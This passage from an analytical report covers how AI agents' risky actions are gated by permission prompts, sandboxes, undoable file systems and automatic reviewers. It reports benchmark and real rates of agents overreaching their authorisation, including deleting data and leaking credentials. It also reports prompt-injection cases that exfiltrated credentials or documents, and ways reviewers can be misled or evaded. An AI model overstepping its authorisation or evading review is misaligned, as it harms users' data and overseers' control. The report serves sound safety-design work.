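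Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. It matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler rules for each condition. It lost in the two conditions with the highest penalty for asking. In a game that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, it scored 1.36 points more than the best simpler rule when the penalty was 0.05 points per question. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while the best simpler rule scored zero, the same as an agent that never asked. Since the model asked only when it estimated a net gain, it must have overestimated how much its questions would help.

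Both approaches assume that the user's answer is informative. Horvitz assigned a fixed utility to asking, and Dong and colleagues simulated users who answered according to what they wanted. If a real user picks the first option without reading, the agent should not update its probabilities, and the question has no value. A permission prompt has the same problem when the user approves everything.

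### When a permission prompt pays

For permission prompts, the catch rate measures how informative the user's answer is. As in the earlier rule for reading a prompt, *p* is the probability that the action is unwanted and *L* is the loss if it goes ahead. Here, *d* is the catch rate and *c* is the loss from the whole interruption. *f* is the share of good actions that users refuse by mistake, and *W* is the loss from each wrong refusal.

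Going ahead without asking loses *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c*, plus the harm from unwanted actions the user misses, plus the cost of wrong refusals. The prompt is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*.

Suppose an action would lose the user 1,000 minutes, about two working days, if it went wrong, and a prompt takes half a minute to answer. Ignoring wrong refusals for now, a perfect reviewer should see the action if *p*, the probability that it is unwanted, is above 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05%. The testers in Anthropic's coding study caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The threshold rises to 0.29% at a 17% catch rate and to 1% at a 5% catch rate, so a tired reviewer's threshold is 20 times a perfect reviewer's. These thresholds are illustrative, since a user's own catch rate could be quite different.

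Wrong refusals raise the threshold further. If users refuse 3% of good actions and each refusal wastes ten minutes, the threshold at a 17% catch rate rises from 0.29% to 0.47%.

The agent's software can also block the action outright. Doctors face a similar choice when they can send a patient home, order an imperfect test, or treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer set for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the test isn't worth doing, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without waiting for it. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both thresholds that include the test's cost and its errors. The formula for the lower threshold becomes the rule above when the catch rate replaces the share of sick patients the test detects and blocking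 replaces treatment.

The table uses these formulas for the same 1,000-minute loss, assuming that blocking a good action wastes ten minutes and that users never refuse one.

| Catch rate | Proceed if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% | 0.05% and 95% | 95% |
| 17% | 0.29% | 0.29% and 1.13% | 1.13% |
| 5% | 0.99% | Never | 0.99% |

With a perfect reviewer, asking is the best choice for almost any action of this kind. At a 17% catch rate it is best only within a narrow range, and at 5% it is never best. That last result assumes a wrong block wastes ten minutes. If it wasted an hour, asking would be best between 1% and 5.9%, even for the tired reviewer.

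### What a prompt costs the prompts after it

The analysis so far includes only the time each prompt takes, but a prompt may also make the user less attentive to the next one. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* treats this as a negative externality, a harm that falls on whoever needs the user's attention next.

If the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. The harm from an extra prompt, in minutes, is that drop multiplied by the expected loss from the actions the user has yet to review in the session, which is the sum of *p* × *L* over those actions. If the expected loss is ten minutes, the harm is 0.0024 × 10 = 0.024 minutes, or about 1.4 seconds. If it is 100 minutes, as it would be with fifty more prompts that each carry a 0.2% chance of a 1,000-minute loss, the harm is about 14 seconds.

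Adding 1.4 seconds to the 30 seconds that the prompt itself takes hardly matters, but adding 14 seconds raises the threshold at a 17% catch rate from 0.29% to 0.44%. These figures too are illustrations, since nobody has shown that the decline is linear. Still, the calculation suggests that needless prompts do the most damage early in a session that has dangerous decisions ahead.

Fatigue would matter more if reliability fell faster. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. This is about eight times as fast as the decline in the example above. The simulation used 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, which a language model and a set of rules had scored for risk. When the reviewer stayed perfectly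 reliable for 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent for review.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 actions, asking about every action was less safe than asking about only some. The simulation doesn't show how much asking is best for real people, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. The idea that a reviewer's accuracy falls with workload comes from earlier research such as *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026).

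When one person supervises several agents, one agent's question can also hold up another's. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that share one person and can look for missing information themselves instead of asking. They proved that agents can't make the best choice if each considers only its own task. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had a total penalty 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model includes separate penalties for notifying the person, for the answer and for the delay, but it assumes that every answer is correct.

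### Small losses and large ones

Under the rule, an agent should usually ask a weak reviewer less often, not more. The table shows the minimum probability that an action is unwanted for a half-minute prompt to be worthwhile, again ignoring wrong refusals and the effect on later prompts.

| Loss if the action is unwanted | Perfect reviewer | 17% catch rate | 5% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | 29% | Never |
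| 100 minutes | 0.5% | 2.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.05% | 0.29% | 1% |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.005% | 0.029% | 0.1% |

If an unwanted action would lose the user ten minutes, a reviewer who catches 17% of unwanted actions should see only those that are at least 29% likely to be unwanted. If an agent's small edits are unwanted that often, improving the agent is more important than adding a prompt. For small actions, it makes sense to let the agent proceed without asking and to make its mistakes easy to undo.

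For actions at the bottom of the table, a prompt is well worth showing even when the reviewer catches few bad actions, but it still leaves most of the risk in place. An action with a 1% chance of causing a 10,000-minute loss, or about four weeks of work, loses 100 minutes on average if it goes ahead unchecked. A prompt with a 17% catch rate brings the average total to 83.5 minutes, including the half minute the prompt takes. If a colleague spent ten minutes checking the action and caught 90% of the bad ones, the total would be 20 minutes.

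A serious action therefore needs a stronger check than a prompt, such as a second person, a trial run on a copy, or a backup. Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on), even with its automatic reviewer. This only helps if they review these changes more carefully than ordinary prompts.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should check data that software has read from financial documents. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that an item is wrong exceeds *c* ÷ *L* plus the share of items still wrong after checking. If 1% of items are wrong after a person has checked them, sending that person items that are 0.5% likely to be wrong is not worthwhile, however much an error would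 cost.

### How often agents overreach

To use the rule, a developer needs an estimate of *p*. Two benchmarks measure overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user's task authorised.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on ordinary requests in 500 scenarios. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. Agents overreached in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, and the software around the model mattered at least as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. An estimate of how often a model overreaches in one product can therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another.

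In a smaller test of 76 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 3.9% of runs when the request spelled out what the user consented to and 15.8% when it didn't. The gap may be smaller in general, since for another model, GLM-4.6, it was 17.1 percentage points in the small test but 2.6 in a larger, more varied set. The automatic scoring also overcounts overreach somewhat. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those scored as overreach were not.

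*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond coding to areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. The researchers ran four models on 286 tasks and found overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software around it. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference overall.

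Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. So developers shouldn't assume that agents take more care when the stakes are high. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient procedure led to more overreach (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%).

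Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is weaker evidence for asking than it looks, because the user was a simulation instructed to refuse every overreach it was asked about, so it caught nearly all of them. The agents also chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where they were already less likely to overreach.

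None of these rates can be used directly as *p*, because they count runs, while a prompt concerns one action, and because both sets of tasks were designed to tempt agents. If every run has 20 actions and a run with overreach has one such action, 19.2% of runs becomes about 1% of actions. Everyday work should produce less overreach. At Gusto, a payroll company, the automatic reviewer has blocked something in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May, according to Anthropic. If every session has 50 actions and a session with a block has only one, about 0.2% of actions are blocked, although some blocks will have been mistakes and the reviewer will have missed some overreach.

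For an action that could waste 1,000 minutes, these two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 0.29% threshold, so developers need figures from their own agents. People who know the tasks can judge a random sample of logged actions of each type, as with hospital alarms. If a sample of *n* actions contains no unwanted ones, developers can be 95% confident that the true rate of unwanted actions is below about 3 ÷ *n*. It takes roughly 1,000 actions, none of them unwanted, to show that *p* is below 0.3%, and 6,000 to show that it is below 0.05%.

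The agent's users should help judge which actions are safe, because views of risk differ. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the 125 actions in each role. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious reviewer only 45.

### How much a mistake would cost

The loss depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action and how far its effects spread. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Fully reversible actions that affected only the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A developer who uses such a scale still has to decide how much lost time or money each grade represents, because a 10 may be thousands of times worse than a 5.

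*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends considering an action's reversibility, scope, cost and novelty, and the agent's confidence about what the user wants. Reversibility, scope and cost help estimate *L*, while novelty and confidence help estimate *p*. The guide also recommends asking for approval before every irreversible action, including every email. That goes too far if the user has just dictated the message and named the recipient. If there is a 0.1% chance that the email is unwanted and fixing the mistake would take 30 minutes, the expected loss is under two seconds.

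Reversible actions can do more harm than they seem to, because people can't undo a mistake they haven't noticed. An early mistake can also spread as later actions build on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this spread in a simple model of how many actions a person should review, which assumes that review always works. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the average harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even for a low-stakes agent. In an example where the harm per action is a third of the cost of review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

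Developers can often reduce the loss (*L*) more easily than they can improve the reviewer's catch rate. If saving a copy before a deletion cuts the loss from 1,000 minutes to ten, then at a 17% catch rate a prompt is worthwhile only when the chance that the deletion is unwanted exceeds 29%, compared with 0.29% without the copy. Nearly all deletions fall below 29%, so they don't need a prompt if a copy is saved.

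### Sorting ten common actions

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) use the term "approval gate" for rules that deny some actions, allow others, and prompt the user about the rest. They sort actions by reversibility and impact, and warn that the gate will stop safe actions if the categories are too coarse and be a burden to maintain if they are too fine. Another risk is that users are prompted by default about any action nobody has classified, even when a prompt wouldn't help.

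The table below compares all three choices for each action. It assumes a 17% catch rate, half a minute per prompt, ten minutes lost for blocking a good action, and no wrong refusals. The probabilities and losses are invented, and they apply when the user hasn't specifically requested the action. A clear request lowers *p*, which can turn an "ask" into a "proceed".

| Action | *p* | *L* (minutes) | Average cost of proceeding, asking, blocking (minutes) | Choice |
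|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file that has a saved history | 2% | 10 | 0.2, 0.7, 9.8 | Proceed |
| Delete `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded code that is easy to restore | 1% | 5 | 0.1, 0.5, 9.9 | Proceed |
| Push code to a branch used only for this task | 1% | 20 | 0.2, 0.7, 9.9 | Proceed |
| Install a new software package | 1% | 500 | 5.0, 4.7, 9.9 | Ask |
| Email someone outside the company | 2% | 300 | 6.0, 5.5, 9.8 | Ask |
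| Make a purchase | 4% | 200 | 8.0, 7.1, 9.6 | Ask |
| Discard unsaved code changes with `git reset --hard` | 3% | 240 | 7.2, 6.5, 9.7 | Ask |
| Delete records from a production database | 1% | 10,000 | 100, 83.5, 9.9 | Block |
| Give itself administrator rights | 5% | 5,000 | 250, 208, 9.5 | Block |
| Publish passwords or private code | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000, 4,151, 5.0 | Block |

"Block" here means that the user can't authorise the action by answering a prompt. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do it has to run the command themselves or leave the automatic-review mode. For the four actions marked "ask", the prompt saves less than a minute on average. If the reviewer caught everything, asking would lose half a minute in every row and would be the best choice for the last seven actions, including all three that are now blocked.

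## Replacing prompts with technical limits and automatic review

Prompts protect users little when they approve by habit, so developers can often protect them better by limiting what the agent can access, making its changes reversible, or having another model check its actions. A person still has to set up these protections and handle the cases they can't resolve.

### Sandboxes

Claude Code originally read files without asking but needed approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, signs of approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, where commands can read files and write to the project folder but have no network access by default. Because this limits the damage a command can do, the agent runs most commands there without asking. Anthropic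 says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

A sandbox restricts what a command can do, no matter how the command is written or why the agent runs it. Without network access, `git push` and `git -C . push` both fail. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send login credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. A reviewer that checks whether the user wanted an action is unlikely to catch this, because the instruction came from the user, but blocking the outside address still stops the credentials from being sent there.

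Sandboxes don't prevent damage inside their boundaries. An agent can still delete files in the project folder or misuse a service it has permission to contact. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry someone else's access key.

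Yue's inbox raises the same difficulty. An agent that tidies mail must be able to reach the mail server, so a sandbox on her computer could not have blocked deleting while allowing archiving. An account that let the agent read and label mail, but not delete it, would have prevented the deletions.

A sandbox that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too strict. An overly strict sandbox makes commands fail, which users soon see, while a leak through a permitted service looks like normal traffic. Isolation can also make leaks harder to spot. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

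Sandboxes need upkeep because new tools often need access to another folder or web address. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that a badly fitting sandbox contributed to 41 of them. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or project builds. When a command fails in the sandbox, many products offer to rerun it outside, which brings back the permission prompt. Repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

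A company can do much of the upkeep centrally. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes how OpenAI configures Codex, its coding agent, for its own staff. The settings require a sandbox and automatically add known development folders. They also allow expected web addresses and require approval only for unfamiliar ones.

### Changes that users can undo

Of the 290 reports, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwritten files accounted for 44% of these, deletions for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, users permanently lost some or all of the data.

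Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, so there was no prompt to misread. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports fell into both groups). In another 28 reports, as in Yue's case, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context. People chose to publish these reports, so the figures don't measure how often such accidents happen.

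Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It looks like an ordinary disk to the agent. After each command, YoloFS lists the files that changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and applies or discards them. The agent can't apply them itself. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file and refuses access if no answer comes in time.

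Suppose an agent builds a program containing a malicious component that tries to copy the user's login key and change their settings. An ordinary permission prompt would show only a routine build command. YoloFS runs the build without asking, but when the component tries to open the key, it stops and shows a prompt naming that file. It also lists the changes to the settings, which the agent or the user can reverse.

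The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as a normal part of the job, for example when a script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected those changes.

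It is unclear whether real users would have done so, because software played the user in these tests. The user must also approve the changes in the final review, and a tired user may accept a long list without reading it. Changes that seemed reasonable to the agent may seem reasonable to the user too. Still, a list of deleted files is easier to judge than a command that hasn't run yet, and the user has to judge it only once.

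On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 approvals per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where approvals fell from 0.8 per task to none. These figures exclude the final review. Codex, which used a sandbox, also averaged 0.4, so the main advantage of YoloFS over a sandbox is that users can undo damage.

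Staging changes this way, like saving a copy before a deletion, makes fewer actions worth a prompt. But it covers only files on the user's computer. A sent email, a payment or a change to a remote database takes effect immediately. Programmers already get some of the same protection from Git, which records earlier versions of a project, but Git tracks only selected files, and the agent can delete the folder that holds Git's records.

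### Claude Code's auto mode

Some actions must reach beyond the sandbox and are hard to undo. In auto mode, Claude Code sends these to an automatic reviewer instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to turning prompts off, but still recommended using it in an isolated environment. In August it became the default on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs and a setup for American health data still started in Manual mode.

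Anthropic lets the agent read and search files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files elsewhere, unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode suspends saved rules that would allow almost any command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which could include an attacker's instructions. The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task.

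A quick check first flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders the flagged actions. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

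In a session with 500 ordinary actions, the quick check alone would wrongly block about 42, and both checks together would block two. But using both makes the reviewer miss more than twice as much overreach, so a company with more at stake might accept more wrong blocks to lower the miss rate. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

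After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. The instruction also forbids reaching the blocked goal by another route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A scripted run stops instead, because nobody is there to ask.

If wrong blocks occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 of them after about 5,000 ordinary actions. Reaching the limit much sooner suggests that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. Auto mode, like a sandbox, therefore needs some upkeep. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the code linked to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks uploads to a company's other code repositories until someone adds them to the settings.

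When the reviewer wrongly blocks an action, the block leaves a record and the agent usually only has to try again. Harmful actions that the reviewer misses are harder to find, because they run and nothing distinguishes them from actions it was right to allow.

### Later tests of auto mode

In August 2026, along with the reviewer's 89% catch rate in the test with professional coders, Anthropic published results from tests on artificial attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted these attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed but missed about 2% of those the old one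 had caught.

The miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% each come from a different set of actions, so they aren't evidence of steady progress. None of the August tests repeated the March test on real overreach, so they don't show whether that miss rate has fallen.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. None of its 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09% against the same models with permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without the reviewer.

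In the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic examined, but it could come from how the company's safety systems flag sessions.

Two equally safe modes can have different shares of harmful sessions among those flagged. Suppose manual and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all 20 harmful sessions. If the systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions are harmful, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode might attract more false flags because its sessions run longer. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. To determine which mode is safer, Anthropic would need to grade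 a random sample of all sessions and compare similar tasks.

### OpenAI's auto-review for Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When the agent needs to do something outside the sandbox, auto-review sends the request to another model instead of the user.

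*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. About 93% of them (9,280) stayed inside the sandbox, so they needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

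Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. These rates don't show how many of those decisions were right. In OpenAI's tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or steal data. When the test also included injections that tried to delete or tamper with data, it refused 90.2% of injections, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional misses minor.

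The two products differ in several ways. The details for Codex come from OpenAI's *Auto-review* as it stood in May 2026 and from tests Michael and Roesner ran in May and June.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use tools that need approval |
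| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Limit on blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Returns to manual approval | Ends the agent's current turn |
| Default | On for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026 | Off in mid-2026 |

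Codex's reviewer has more information, so it can check, for example, whether the agent created the file it is trying to delete. But it also reads any instructions an attacker has hidden in that information. Anthropic found that giving its own reviewer the agent's messages and results made it worse at recognising overreach.

When Codex's reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again. Unlike Claude Code's "don't ask again", this approval doesn't expand the agent's permissions for later.

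In the Trajectory Labs test, 19.03% of prompt injections succeeded against Codex with no restrictions and 5.83% with auto-review. The success rate was about 70% lower in auto-review mode, although the sandbox may account for some of the reduction. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the results may not apply to the current version.

### Objections to automatic review

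Automatic reviewers still miss harmful actions, and they let agents do more work unattended. In the comparison with professional coders, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, so auto mode would have to lead agents to attempt about eight times as many before more got through. That seems unlikely, since Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies complete only about 25% more code changes. But if a careful person would catch 80% of dangerous commands, attempts would not even have to double for auto mode to let more through.

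Willison worries most about attackers who disguise harmful steps as ordinary setup instructions, and doubts that any reviewer could reliably stop them. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm. Anthropic's article on containment also recommends limiting access first and using models as an additional check. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Codex's reviewer. They add that auto-review isn't a reliable defence against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

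Users also have little insight into how a reviewer decides. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make people choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer they can barely see or control. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. In one case, the model approved creating an email draft. Users could prevent such approvals only by blocking the tool altogether.

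Claude Code and Codex are more open about this. Users can turn automatic review off, read the reviewer's instructions and change some of them. But users can't tell from the instructions how the reviewer will apply them, and Anthropic's account of the misses suggests that the reviewer usually errs in applying them. None of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner examined is a ready replacement. Twelve enforce permissions without relying on a model's judgement, but none of those twelve has both formally defined rules and little effort for the user.

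*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that models can't replace people in these decisions. It covers 59 papers and 21 products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products used approval during a run, and none relied on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's intentions. The paper treats this as evidence that companies had found human involvement more reliable. That evidence is weaker now, because auto mode, which was already available as a preview, used a model to make much the same judgment and has since become a default.

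The paper's other arguments are stronger. Requests are often vague, and a model has no access to preferences the user never mentioned. The same manipulation can mislead both an agent and its reviewer. Missing information is a good reason to ask a clarifying question but a weaker reason to show a permission prompt, because a user who approves by habit doesn't supply the information. The paper recommends that models handle the clear cases and people decide the rest.

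Most of the evidence for automatic reviewers comes from the companies that sell them. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs are separate companies, but they tested auto mode for Anthropic. OpenAI's figures come from its own staff and test cases. A company can check a reviewer itself with the kind of seeded test described earlier. This is easier than testing people because the reviewer doesn't get tired and can judge hundreds of harmful commands and similar-looking harmless ones in an afternoon. The company should repeat the test after every major update.

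Even satisfied customers limit what they leave to the reviewer. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies for Anthropic. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns auto mode off when an agent works on production systems and checks each action by hand.

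## Using standing rules and past answers to ask less often

A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action. The manager at Garner Health set one by stopping the automatic reviewer from approving messages to other people. Such a rule lets an agent follow the user's wishes without asking each time. Software can also try to predict the user's answer from earlier ones. Both methods reduce the number of prompts, but they rely on decisions that people may have made too broadly or without much thought.

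### A trial of rules that users write

In August 2026 Yan compared three permission designs in an online experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. Eleven were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

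One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an automatic reviewer let eight necessary actions run and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

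| | Approval of every action | Automatic reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between the actions and their order, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer, but after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

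Most of the rules left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people each faced seven overreach actions, for a total of 245. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the user, who approved 133. Users had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

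The rules didn't reliably save time over the single day either. Writing them took about 31 seconds, most of the roughly 45 seconds that people saved on prompts. People wouldn't need to write the same rules again on later days, so the saving could grow.

### Why fewer prompts didn't bring better decisions

People who wrote rules approved more of the overreach than people who saw every action, even though it made up 52% of their prompts rather than 39%. Removing harmless prompts should give people more reason to read the rest. But eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone or teach them to expect harmless requests, so there may have been little fatigue for the rules to relieve. The study doesn't show what rules would do for someone who has answered prompts for weeks.

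Haste doesn't explain the difference, since people who wrote rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt and people who saw every action spent about eight. The rule-writing group may have turned their most cautious choices into "never" rules, leaving prompts only where they were inclined to approve, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if they would have refused every overreach action that their "allow" and "never" rules covered, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

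Yan could not determine the cause. Perhaps people who had just told the assistant to ask saw each request as a sign that it was behaving well, and trusted it more. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling did not indicate how much overreach they blocked.

The broad categories explain some of the "ask" rules. Forbidding all spending would have stopped the requested airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for the private-information category, where both actions were overreach. They couldn't know what requests were coming, so keeping the decision open seemed sensible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of practitioners likewise refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. But people often decide differently when the request arrives. In 56 cases, someone had said before the task that the assistant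 should never take a certain kind of action, then written an "ask" rule that covered it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Not all these approvals were mistakes, since a user can reasonably decide on the spot that they want something extra. For example, nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, but 88% of the people who saw every action approved the call, as did all 31 rule-writers who got the prompt. The study therefore measures how often people let the assistant go beyond its task, not how often they let it do harm.

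The groups were also small, and Yan filled the rules group with later recruits instead of assigning everyone at random. The gap was 25.0 points among the 94 people who joined before that, so the late recruits didn't create it. But only 16 of those 94 had written rules. Everyone followed a script and risked none of their own money or messages.

Rules in plain language can also fail because software must work out which actions they cover. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by what they could do, then simulated "never" rules. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Referring the model's least confident classifications to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident in its wrong classifications.

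### Remembering the first answer

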